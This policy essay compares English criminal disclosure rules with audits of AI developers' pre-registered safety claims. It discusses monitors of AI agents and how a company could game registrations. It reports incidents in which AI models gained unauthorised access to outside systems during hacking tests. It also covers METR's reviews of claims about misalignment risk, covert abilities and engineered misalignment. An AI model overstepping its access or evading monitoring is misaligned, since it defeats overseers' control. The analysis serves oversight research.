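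In the monitoring example, the developer would have to argue that real violations are no harder to detect than planted ones, that staff act on alerts in time and that agents seldom break rules. Each claim has its own evidence, so an auditor who doubted the second could ask how long staff took to respond to past alerts, which the auditor would not have thought to ask from the 95% figure alone.

A safety case states a developer's claim in a testable form, but the developer usually hasn't fixed that claim before seeing the evidence. Its author gathers results, builds the argument around them and may keep revising the argument for as long as the system is in use. Critics in other industries say that safety cases can give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners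 consider it effective.

Developers do make some commitments in advance, in the safety frameworks that cover all their advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these frameworks rest on "if-then commitments", under which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of capability. Many also call for a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A framework sets the threshold, but the company makes a safety claim only when it asserts that a particular model is below it, or that the safeguards for a model above it are sufficient. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a new model had crossed a threshold. A register of claims would need to allow that answer, or companies would have an incentive to sound more certain than they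 are.

### Registering a test protocol

Another group of proposals concerns the tests. The most detailed is *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for planning, registering and reporting AI evaluations. They observe that leading developers say very little in recent reports about why they chose the benchmarks they reported or whether they ran others that they left out. They compare this to medicine, where drug makers often buried evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects.

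Under PREP-Eval, the person who carries out the evaluation registers it. This evaluator may work for the developer, an outside auditor or a customer. Before collecting any data, the evaluator writes down the project's purpose, what will be measured, the methods and the reasons for choosing them, how the results will be analysed and what would count as success. The evaluator then submits this plan to a repository that timestamps it. The registration can be public, or private with access for selected people such as a review board.

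The evaluator may still depart from the plan. Pilot runs often expose faults, and PREP-Eval asks for a record of each adjustment. The evaluator files a final report alongside the original plan and must identify and explain every departure from it. In the monitoring example, the testers could still drop ten violations they thought were badly made, but anyone comparing the two documents would see that they had planned for 200, reported on 190 and dropped only violations the monitor had missed.

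Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six cases, including a search for prompts that make an older language model state falsehoods. Five apply the protocol retrospectively to other researchers' studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. The cases show what a registration would look like, but not whether evaluators behave differently when they have to register. Carro and colleagues designed the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and it may not cover everything a large laboratory has to do. But they think it is most valuable where results will serve as evidence, as in an audit.

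NIST, the American standards agency, covers similar topics in its draft guidance, AI 800-2. It released the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The guidance deals with tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. Its three parts cover, in order, defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary and written for technical staff at any organisation that evaluates AI, and a developer could follow all of it without asserting that its model is safe.

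Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union have since built on that draft. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, they tell outside evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. Evaluators who later refine the test should document what they changed, why, and how that affected the results. The guidance does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards, so it would not apply to the planted violations.

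In all three documents, the evaluator states a plan. The plan may be very useful to an auditor because it shows which test results should exist, but it doesn't commit the developer to any conclusion about risk. An evaluator could register a flawless test of the monitor while the company avoided saying what detection rate it considers safe.

Vishwarupe and colleagues want conference papers to include an inventory that lists every safety claim, its scope, the material a reader would need to check it and the main uncertainties. Authors would release that material publicly or, where publication would be dangerous, show it to confidential reviewers. If they could do neither, they could still mention the claim, but could not rely on it to show that a model is below a threshold or fit for release. The inventory would arrive with the finished paper, so it would make claims explicit but would not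 show that authors had settled on them before seeing the results. It would also miss claims that companies publish only on their own websites.

### Reports that developers owe to regulators and the public

European and Californian rules require developers, rather than evaluators, to put a position in writing. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the European Union's AI Act. Its part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs drafted it assuming that the obligations on severe risks would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

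A company that signs the code writes a framework for its whole business and a report on each model. The framework sets out the criteria the company will use to judge whether a risk is acceptable, the tiers into which it divides each risk, and the safeguards each tier calls for. The company also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

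The report on the model contains the safety claim. In it, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including its safety margins, and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. If one of the stated conditions occurs, or a serious incident undermines the justification, the company must update the report and log what it changed and why.

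The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. A company the office considers to be acting in good faith may take up to 15 business days longer, but must still send the justification straight away in an interim report. The public may get only a summary.

In California, the duty comes from a 2025 law, SB 53, now *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Every developer of frontier models must publish a short report before or at release, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Only large developers, those with revenues above $500 million, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework and regularly send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic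 risk from internal use of their models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reads the law as requiring a company to explain in its framework why it believes its safeguards are adequate. That reading is generous, because the section requires the company to describe how it approaches reviewing its assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release, which it could do without defending the outcome for any particular model. California therefore requires much less of a claim than the European code does, but more of it must be public.

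In the European report, unlike under most of the other schemes, the developer commits to a conclusion before the regulator sends follow-up requests. The developer therefore cannot adjust the conclusion to what the regulator turns out to be looking for, but it has already run its own tests and can still adjust the conclusion to what it found. An evaluator who follows PREP-Eval commits before the test, but need not commit the developer to anything. Ideally, the developer would fix a pre-registered safety claim before it has test results and before the regulator's requests arrive, but neither Europe nor California requires both.

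### Fixing a claim without publishing it

Developers have reason to keep a precise claim private, because the full text might reveal how a safeguard works or what it misses. California allows a company to redact its published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The company must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. Outsiders then have to trust the company not to alter the original.

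Cryptography can remove the need for that trust. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces a string usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a very different string. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

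The developer writes out its claim, attaches a long random string called a salt and computes the hash of the two together:

hash = SHA-256(salt + claim)

The developer sends the hash to an independent timestamping service, which signs it with the date and time. The developer publishes nothing else until months later, when it releases the claim's text and the salt. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches the timestamped one, the text must have existed in exactly that form on that date. The salt stops people from guessing the claim before its release. Safety claims tend to follow a pattern, so without a salt a rival could compute the hash of "at least 90%", "at least 91%" and so on until one matched. The claim can also include hashes of other files, such as the test set and the scoring software, so that any later change to them can be detected too.

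A timestamp shows that a claim is at least as old as its date, but not that the test came later. A developer that holds all the evidence could run the test on Monday, register a suitable claim on Tuesday and announce the result on Friday. Carro and colleagues call this "post-registration" and think public registration discourages it, because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan that somebody who had already run the test could not make. In the monitoring example, an auditor could prevent it more directly by choosing the 200 violations after the developer had registered the claim.

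An auditor cannot tie a request to a claim it has not read, so if claims are to focus requests, the developer has to show them to the auditor in confidence before the requests begin. The sealed hash then keeps the text from rivals and the public for a while, and lets them check later that the auditor worked from the original version.

### Why sealed claims need a registry

Because making a hash takes almost no effort, a developer could lodge several claims and open only the one that turned out best. The monitor in the earlier example, which really catches 92% of violations, would pass a single test about 7% of the time if the registered rule only required it to flag at least 190 out of 200. A developer that lodged ten sealed claims, each tied to a different set of 200 violations, would have a roughly even chance of passing at least one test. It could then open that claim, with a genuine timestamp,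 and never mention the other nine.

Software for timestamping claims does not stop users from publishing only some of them. *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs*, the documentation for a tool that checks test records against an earlier hash, notes that users are not committed to publishing every claim they register. It treats selective publication as a matter of conduct that a file format cannot resolve.

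A registry could solve this problem by making the number of claims public while keeping their text secret. An independent body would keep a numbered list of claims, showing the developer, the system and the date by which the developer had to reveal each claim. Auditors would disregard claims timestamped elsewhere. A developer that missed the date would have to reveal the claim late or explain publicly why it had withdrawn it. The auditor in the example would see ten entries for the same monitor and could ask for the results of all ten tests. Carro and colleagues say that AI evaluation will need a repository of registrations, but they do not specify who would run it.

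### Who holds the evidence and who must prove the case

With a registry of this kind, developers could state their positions in advance about as firmly as an accused does in the Crown Court, though their situation would be very different.

| | The accused | The prosecution | An AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds most of the evidence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must prove the case | Generally not | Yes | Yes, if the reviewer expects a safety case |
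| Gains by stating a position | Access to more material | A more focused search and fewer late complaints | Fewer and narrower requests |
| Must hand over material that harms its own case | Generally not | Yes | Only where a law or an agreement says so |

An accused gives a defence statement and then receives material from the prosecution, whereas a developer would register a claim and then hand over its own material to auditors. This difference undermines the bargain behind the defence statement, under which an accused who says little has little basis for asking for more disclosure. If auditors could ask only about registered claims, a developer would benefit from registering a vague or narrow one. The company with the monitor, for example, could leave slow violations out of its claim, and the auditor would lose the right to ask about them.

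The developer resembles the prosecution on both the evidence and the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues explain that the reviewer of a safety case assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. This presumption restores some of the missing incentive, because a developer that made no claim about slow violations would get no assurance about them, and whoever decided on the release would have to treat that risk as uncontrolled. But the presumption comes from safety engineering and does not apply everywhere. The Californian section, for example, requires large developers to publish their assessments but sets no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

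The developer's registered claim is therefore closer to the prosecution's disclosure management document. But prosecutors cannot use that document to limit which issues the defence may raise. If the developer's claims alone determined which of the auditor's requests were relevant, the developer would have a power over the auditor that English law does not give prosecutors over the accused.

The strict counterpart of a defence statement would be a list of issues from the auditor, who, like the accused, lacks the evidence and wants it. Modelled on section 6A, the list would state which parts of the developer's claim the auditor disputes, why, and what facts the auditor relies on. For the monitor, the auditor might dispute that planted violations resemble real ones, because all 200 took place within a single session. It might then ask for the records of every real violation that staff discovered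 in the past year.

Even that counterpart is imperfect, because the accused in the pub fight knew which week of messages to ask for, while an auditor has no memory of what happened inside the company. The auditor knows only what the developer has published, what it has learned from auditing other companies and what former employees may have told it, so it often could not name an issue until it had seen some of the evidence. The written reply that Fisher proposes for the largest criminal cases suits an auditor better than a defence statement does, because it deals with the search rather than with what happened.

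An AI audit could still follow the Crown Court's order of stages. A developer could register its claims and hand over a standard set of evidence, and the auditor would then list the issues. The developer would search again with those issues in mind, and both sides could test whether a later request was relevant. They would need someone to settle disagreements, because a private audit does not automatically have anyone in the judge's role.

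The prosecutor's continuing duty to disclose also carries over, and it matters more for a developer than the rule on requests. An engineer might find that the monitor was switched off for two nights in March, when nobody had planted any violations. The developer's claim covers only the share of planted violations that the monitor flags, and no auditor would know to ask about those nights. A prosecutor who learned of something similar would have to disclose it unasked, but the developer could keep it quiet under a scheme that borrowed only the defence statement.

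## The case for tying requests to claims stated in advance

The judges and lawyers who have reviewed English criminal procedure since 2001 want the accused to say early what is in dispute, largely to save time. Delay has since become a more pressing problem. Leveson's *Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) reports that the Crown Court had nearly 80,000 open cases in September 2025 and that the worst-affected courts were listing trials into 2030.

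### Finding the issues early and preventing ambush

Sir Robin Auld, an appeal judge, dealt with the main objection of principle in his *Review of the Criminal Courts of England and Wales* (2001). He wrote that a criminal trial "is not a game" in which a guilty defendant should have a sporting chance. The prosecution must still prove its case, and the accused need not incriminate himself. Auld thought that asking the accused to say in advance what he disputes was compatible with both principles. On this view, the accused loses only the chance to surprise the other side.

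Lawyers call a defence first revealed at trial an ambush. Suppose the man accused of wounding outside the pub had first mentioned the bottle and the £900 debt when he gave evidence. The prosecution would have had little time to find out whether anyone else saw a bottle, so a false story might have gone unchallenged. If the story was true, the delay would have hurt the accused too, because nobody would have searched the complainant's phone for messages about the debt.

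Gross based his argument on the amount of work disclosure involves, citing a schedule of unused material that ran to over 10,000 pages. He thought identifying the issues early was critical to keeping disclosure manageable. He wanted courts to show "scant tolerance" of "speculative sniping" at the prosecution's disclosure, and of defence statements that were late or uninformative. But he said the prosecution must first have its own disclosure in order, which he called "the indispensable trigger" for expecting the defence to help.

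Gross and a fellow judge, Lord Justice Treacy, later proposed a much tighter link between requests and the defence statement. Local Government Lawyer reported that they wanted defence lawyers to make every disclosure request in an addendum to the defence statement instead of in correspondence, with a justification signed by both the solicitor and the barrister. However, the judges did not think the defence was mainly to blame. They wrote in *Further review of disclosure in criminal proceedings* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2012) that people had raised far more concerns about failures by the prosecution, and that prosecution delays sometimes caused the defence's failures.

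Fisher argues that both sides gain from identifying the issues early. The prosecutor can refine the case and simplify the allegations, while the accused has a reason to reconsider a plea of not guilty. In an article for Counsel, a magazine for barristers, he predicts that early engagement would also reduce the number of section 8 applications. When one arrived late, the judge would consider five things:

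- whether a fair trial requires the material;
- whether disclosing it would breach data protection law;
- how far the defence had engaged with the prosecution's disclosure management document;
- the reasons for the delay;
- how much the application might disrupt the trial.

So an accused with a good reason could still succeed at a late stage. The Home Office has agreed to ask the committee that writes the criminal procedure rules to consider adopting these factors.

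Leveson would go further, and recommends letting judges stop either side from raising an issue at trial that it did not raise at the first main hearing, unless it has good cause for the delay. The Home Office sees value in this, but only for disclosure issues and with safeguards for a fair trial. The senior judges were more reserved, promising in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) to consider the idea carefully in light of judges' existing powers and any risk to the right to a fair trial.

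The reviewers also want to spare officers handling material that nobody needs. Leveson would abolish the presumption that prosecutors should disclose certain common records, because it leads them to hand over quantities of material that may not meet the disclosure test. Fisher reports that in 2023 the police spent the equivalent of 306 full-time officers' hours building files, listing material and redacting it for cases that ended with the Crown Prosecution Service. A defence statement could not have saved that time, because it comes only after a case has reached the Crown Court. It can save time only in the later searches.

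### Applying the argument to AI audits

A rule confining auditors to a developer's registered claims would go well beyond the proposals for AI described so far. Carro and colleagues want evaluators to register their test plans, and Vishwarupe and colleagues want papers to list their safety claims, but neither group would stop an auditor from asking about other matters. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look beyond what the developer claims. Supporters of such a rule would therefore have to adapt arguments made for other purposes.

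One argument for tying requests to claims stated in advance is relevance, since a request that names an issue is easier to answer and to referee. Civil courts apply the same reasoning, because each side sets out its case in writing before disclosure. In *Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon OBE & Ors v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2026), the claimants wanted documents from a third party to show that a man had given inconsistent accounts. The High Court refused, partly because the trial could resolve the issues in the parties' written cases without the documents. The judge added that the rule on third-party disclosure did not exist merely to help parties mount "collateral attacks on credibility".

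A registered claim would give an audit a set of written issues comparable to those in a civil case. But a civil claimant writes half of the issues, whereas under this rule the developer would write all of them. The argument from relevance does not show that the developer should choose the issues.

Another argument for tying requests to claims stated in advance is that each disclosure can create risks and extra work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them, and that repeating a company's tests exactly could reveal sensitive intellectual property. Fisher objects to giving the defence open access to police files because both sides would have to read the same material, and the prosecution would first have to remove confidential information from many documents in which the defence had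 no interest. Likewise, a developer would have to remove customers' personal data from its logs before handing them over, even if the auditor never opened most of them.

Broad requests also use up the auditor's time. Suppose the company with the monitor has 60,000 records of sessions in which agents worked for its staff. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person. An auditor interested only in violations spread over several days might need just the 900 sessions that lasted that long, which would take 30 hours to read. It could spend the remaining time on the suspicious sessions. A company with something to hide might welcome the broader request, since a damaging record is easier to miss among 60,000 than among 900.

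The concern about leaks is weaker where auditors can inspect material on the developer's premises without taking copies, because the developer can then prevent material from leaving the building without restricting what auditors may ask to see.

Supporters of the rule could also point out that a developer that states its claim in advance can't fit the claim to its results, so the results can show the claim to be false. Stating the claim first would also protect the developer from being unfairly surprised by an auditor who chose a standard only after looking through the evidence.

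A statistical version of this argument explains why fishing can mislead even an honest auditor. Suppose an auditor compares two versions of the monitor on 40 independent measures, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the two versions are in fact equally good, the auditor should expect two false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87

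An auditor who searches this way will therefore find an apparent difference about 87% of the time. If the developer had registered a single measure and the auditor had tested only that, the chance of a false alarm would have been 5%.

This is a good reason to distrust an unexpected result, but not to forbid the search that produced it. The auditor could check the result with a fresh test on that one measure. Many damaging discoveries in an audit would not be statistical. If an email shows that staff switched the monitor off for two nights, it does not matter how many other emails the auditor read before finding it.

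The last argument is that developers would be easier to compare if they all registered the same claims. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors' results are hard to compare since the assessors design their studies differently, partly because the field lacks technical standards. If every developer registered the share of planted violations that its monitor flagged within ten minutes, auditors could ask each of them for the same records. The register would also show which claims a developer had left out. If four companies made a claim about slow violations and a fifth did not, the fifth company's customers and regulators could ask why.

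Developers' claims would be comparable only if the registry prescribed the measures. If developers wrote their own claims, one might count alerts raised within ten minutes and another those raised within a day, and both could truthfully report 95%. Developers would also need to plant violations of similar difficulty. Imposing common measures would take away some of each developer's control over the audit.

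### Investigators who must already name a purpose

Some public bodies with strong powers to demand information already have to explain their requests. Under Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission may require companies to supply all the information it needs for a competition investigation. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request and specify the information it wants. A company can then judge whether a question goes beyond the investigation, and it can challenge a binding demand in court.

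HeidelbergCement, a German maker of building materials, won such a challenge. The Commission suspected cement companies of sharing out markets and coordinating prices, and in 2011 it ordered HeidelbergCement to answer a very long questionnaire covering many kinds of information. The European Court of Justice annulled the order in 2016. It found that the Commission had described its suspicions so briefly and vaguely that neither the company nor the judges could tell whether the information was necessary.

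The court accepted that a regulator may be unable to say much at the start of an investigation. But the Commission could have been more precise by 2011, when more than two years had passed since its first inspections and it had already sent several questionnaires. The same approach would suit an audit. Early requests could be fairly broad, but later ones would have to reflect what the auditor had learned.

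Article 91 of the European Union's AI Act contains a matching requirement. The Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for any further information needed to assess whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Because the wording is so close to the competition rule's, a developer that thought a request too vague would probably rely on the HeidelbergCement judgment.

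English law has recently limited police requests for counselling records. Fisher reports concern that officers had been taking too much personal information from people who reported crimes. In 2022 the Information Commissioner, who oversees data protection, noted that victims often felt victimised again because their private lives received far more scrutiny than the suspect's. Under the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024, investigators may request counselling records only if they have reason to believe that the information is likely to have "substantial probative value" to a reasonable line of inquiry.

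In all these examples, the investigator chooses the purpose. The Commission can investigate a cartel that every company denies, and it can ask an AI developer about a risk that the developer's safety report leaves out, as long as the question relates to compliance with the Act. These laws are good precedents for making auditors explain their requests, but not for accepting only explanations that refer to the developer's claims.

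### Fitting the audit to its purpose

The Frontier Model Forum also wants outside assessments to be "fit-for-purpose", and it describes three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, testing the model's safety by different methods, and adding expertise that the developer lacks. Confirmation is closest to an audit of registered claims. The Forum divides it into three kinds of check, each of which requires different material.

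| Kind of check | Question | What the assessor may need |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Does the result hold when somebody else runs the test? | A nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules |
| Review of methods | Does the test measure what the developer says it does? | The test's design, the reasons for it and the statistical methods |
| Review of the whole argument | Do the results justify the conclusion about safety? | The risk analysis, the test results and the criteria for the decision |

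The Forum's advice on replication shows how a precise claim can narrow a request. Assessors rarely need to rerun every test, so they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. If a developer reports that its model is just below the threshold for a dangerous ability to do AI research by itself, the assessor can repeat the tests of that ability and skip the others.

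The Forum says targeted confirmation of claims may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold, but a model near or above one might also benefit from open-ended testing, with methods the assessor chooses. It also acknowledges that a review of documents shows how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. The Forum represents the companies that outsiders would assess, so it has reason to favour narrow assessments, which makes its support for open-ended testing more persuasive.

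Its advice is also difficult to apply, because no one can decide that confirmation is enough without knowing how far the model is from the threshold. The usual evidence for that is the developer's own testing. An auditor would have to check the developer's claim independently before accepting it as a reason for a narrower audit.

A more moderate rule, based on the English proposals, would avoid some of these problems. The developer would first have to hand over a standard set of evidence, in line with Gross's condition that the prosecution must put its own disclosure in order. An auditor's requests would then normally have to concern a registered claim, but the auditor could raise a new issue with good cause, as in Leveson's proposal.

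In the monitoring example, a developer might leave slow violations out of its claim but register the earlier trial that went badly. The auditor would then have good cause to ask about slow violations. If the developer left out that trial too, the auditor might have no grounds for asking, and the rule would block the request that was most needed.

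## The case for letting auditors set the scope

A rule that confines auditors to registered claims lets the developer decide what auditors examine. The company with the monitor could keep slow violations out of an audit by registering an accurate claim that did not cover them. The gravest risk may be one the developer makes no claim about, and an auditor would then have no registered claim on which to base a request.

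### Risks that a developer leaves out

Some omissions are deliberate, but Brundage and colleagues also describe subtler pressures. Developers compete on speed and capability while judging whether their own systems are safe enough to release. Safety teams can be pressed to narrow the scope of their work or approve a model early so that it launches on time. People in close-knit teams may keep their doubts to themselves.

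A developer may not know about a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found these incidents by scanning the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online.

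That scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling records for METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

If Anthropic had registered a claim in July that there were only three incidents, the claim would have been sincere but wrong. An auditor who checked it against the 141,000 transcripts would have confirmed it. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, but they did so because they were preparing records for an outsider.

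*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second general risk assessment, mentions another oversight. Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The gap affected its assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons. Letting auditors raise new issues with good cause might not have helped in either case, because nobody yet had a reason to raise them.

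### What an audit should cover

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as both verifying a developer's claims and evaluating the company against standards such as regulations. A register of claims could guide the verification, but an auditor who evaluates a company against a regulation has to ask about everything the regulation covers, whether or not the developer has made a claim about it.

They want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors should also consider the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because examining one component in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion. In the monitoring example, the claim that the monitor flags 95% of violations could be true even if half the company's agents ran on machines without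 the monitor. An audit limited to products on sale would also miss models that the company uses only internally.

The four levels of assurance mainly reflect how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor does | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and reports mainly on a particular system | A starting point for all developers of advanced AI, and the best of current practice |
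| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly | Research and pilots, because it is not yet feasible |
| 4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and pilots, because it is not yet feasible |

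An audit confined to registered claims best suits the lowest level of assurance. At higher levels, an auditor increasingly has to allow for the possibility that the company is mistaken or dishonest, and a dishonest company could write its claims to avoid whatever it was hiding. A developer that wanted the highest level would therefore have to give up control of the audit's scope.

### Following a lead without moving the goalposts

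Brundage and colleagues want audits to follow a standard process that lets auditors choose their methods and adjust the scope as issues emerge. Auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. The company may correct factual errors, but it should not unduly influence the conclusions.

The choice of measure can change the result. The company with the monitor counts a violation as flagged if an alert appears within ten minutes. An auditor might learn that an agent can copy a file of passwords and send it out in two minutes, and decide to count only alerts that come in time to stop the transfer. The monitor could then pass the company's test and fail the auditor's, even if both agree on the facts.

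Brundage and colleagues also advise pre-registering evaluation protocols. This is compatible with letting auditors change the scope as they go, because a protocol fixes how somebody will run and judge one test without limiting which other tests may follow. As under PREP-Eval, it commits the person running the test.

Suppose the auditor registers a plan to plant 200 violations, each within a single session, and to pass the monitor if it flags at least 197. Two days later an engineer mentions the earlier trial, in which the monitor missed 9 of 40 slow violations. The auditor should finish the first test as planned and report the result. It can then register a second plan for slow violations, with its own sample size and pass mark, before planting any.

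Without the first registration, an auditor disappointed by a good result could change the pass mark or quietly swap one test for another. The auditor also needs the freedom to add a second test, because otherwise it would have to ignore the engineer. An auditor determined to find fault could still keep adding tests until the monitor failed one, so auditors should number their protocols and report every result. They should also keep each plan from the developer until the test is over, because a developer that knew which violations to expect could adjust the monitor to catch them.

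### Inspectors and litigants

The rule against fishing comes from litigation, where each side has a case to prove or answer and the court confines the evidence to the issues between them. Public inspectors work differently. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court considered a demand by the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, for detailed reports from a group of salt producers. The Commission wanted to check that they were complying with an order it had already obtained against them over their pricing.

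The Supreme Court upheld the demand. It compared the Commission to a grand jury, which can investigate because it suspects an offence or just to make sure that nobody has committed one. Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote the opinion, observed that judges had once barred agencies from open-ended searches for evidence merely because courts could not conduct them. He saw no reason to treat an agency charged with enforcing the law like a party to a lawsuit.

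Under the decision, inspectors can demand information only if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. But relevance depends on the purpose of the inquiry, not on the company's account of itself, so the salt producers could not have avoided a question about discounts by leaving discounts out of their report.

An AI auditor's task is more like the Commission's than a litigant's. An audit usually starts without an accusation, and its users want to know whether the company is safe, including in ways nobody has yet disputed. An auditor should therefore not have to suspect a specific fault before asking for records.

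The comparison is weaker when it comes to the evaluators' powers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

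Gyges's point about revocable access is serious. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but an evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to pursue an unwelcome subject, even if the agreement allows it. If a company refuses access, the evaluator can perhaps say so publicly, but cannot compel the company to answer. *Morton Salt* is therefore a good precedent for a regulator, or for auditors whose access the law guarantees. For a voluntary audit, it shows only that it is reasonable to ask for a wide scope.

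### METR's review of a claim that risk was low

The closest real case to an audit of claims stated in advance is METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In August, Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) was low as of July. The company's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

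Anthropic divided its argument into eight claims, which in plainer words are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. The models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has missed.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is low.
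5. If known misalignment or the situational kind threatened a catastrophe, safeguards would probably prevent or limit it.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to do the same for the general kind that Anthropic has missed.
7. Anthropic has considered a sufficient range of ways in which harm could come about.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

The seventh claim partly answers the objection about missing risks. An auditor restricted to registered claims could still ask about a danger that the report left out, because an important omission would make the seventh claim false. A registry could require every developer to make such a claim. But then almost any request about a serious risk would concern a registered claim, so restricting auditors to those claims would narrow their requests much less.

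Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained material withheld from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the researchers say none of their conclusions changed while the company was checking the text.

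Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged that the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their overall conclusion did not change, because it did not rest mainly on the monitoring. Monitoring will matter more for future models, since greater capabilities will remove the main reason for thinking that the risk is low. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favourable an impression of the monitoring, even after checking every claim.

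The review also has limits as evidence for letting auditors set the scope, because Jurkovic and colleagues did not choose where to look, and Anthropic had selected even the withheld examples. It shows that seeing more than a developer publishes is valuable, but not how much more an auditor would find by searching the developer's files.

When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that two earlier models posed a very low risk of sabotage, it followed up the company's points and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. A developer's claims can therefore lead to useful requests for evidence. But Anthropic revised its report several times during the review, so the claims were not fixed in advance.

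In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It found that the argument overlooked a possible danger, that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also relied on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The wider scope helped Anthropic, because an auditor limited to the company's evidence would probably have disagreed with a claim that METR thought was correct.

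By November METR had much deeper access, including extensive non-public data beyond the risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers, but METR could disclose this. A developer can thus give an auditor broad access and still keep secrets, though readers then have to trust the auditor's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

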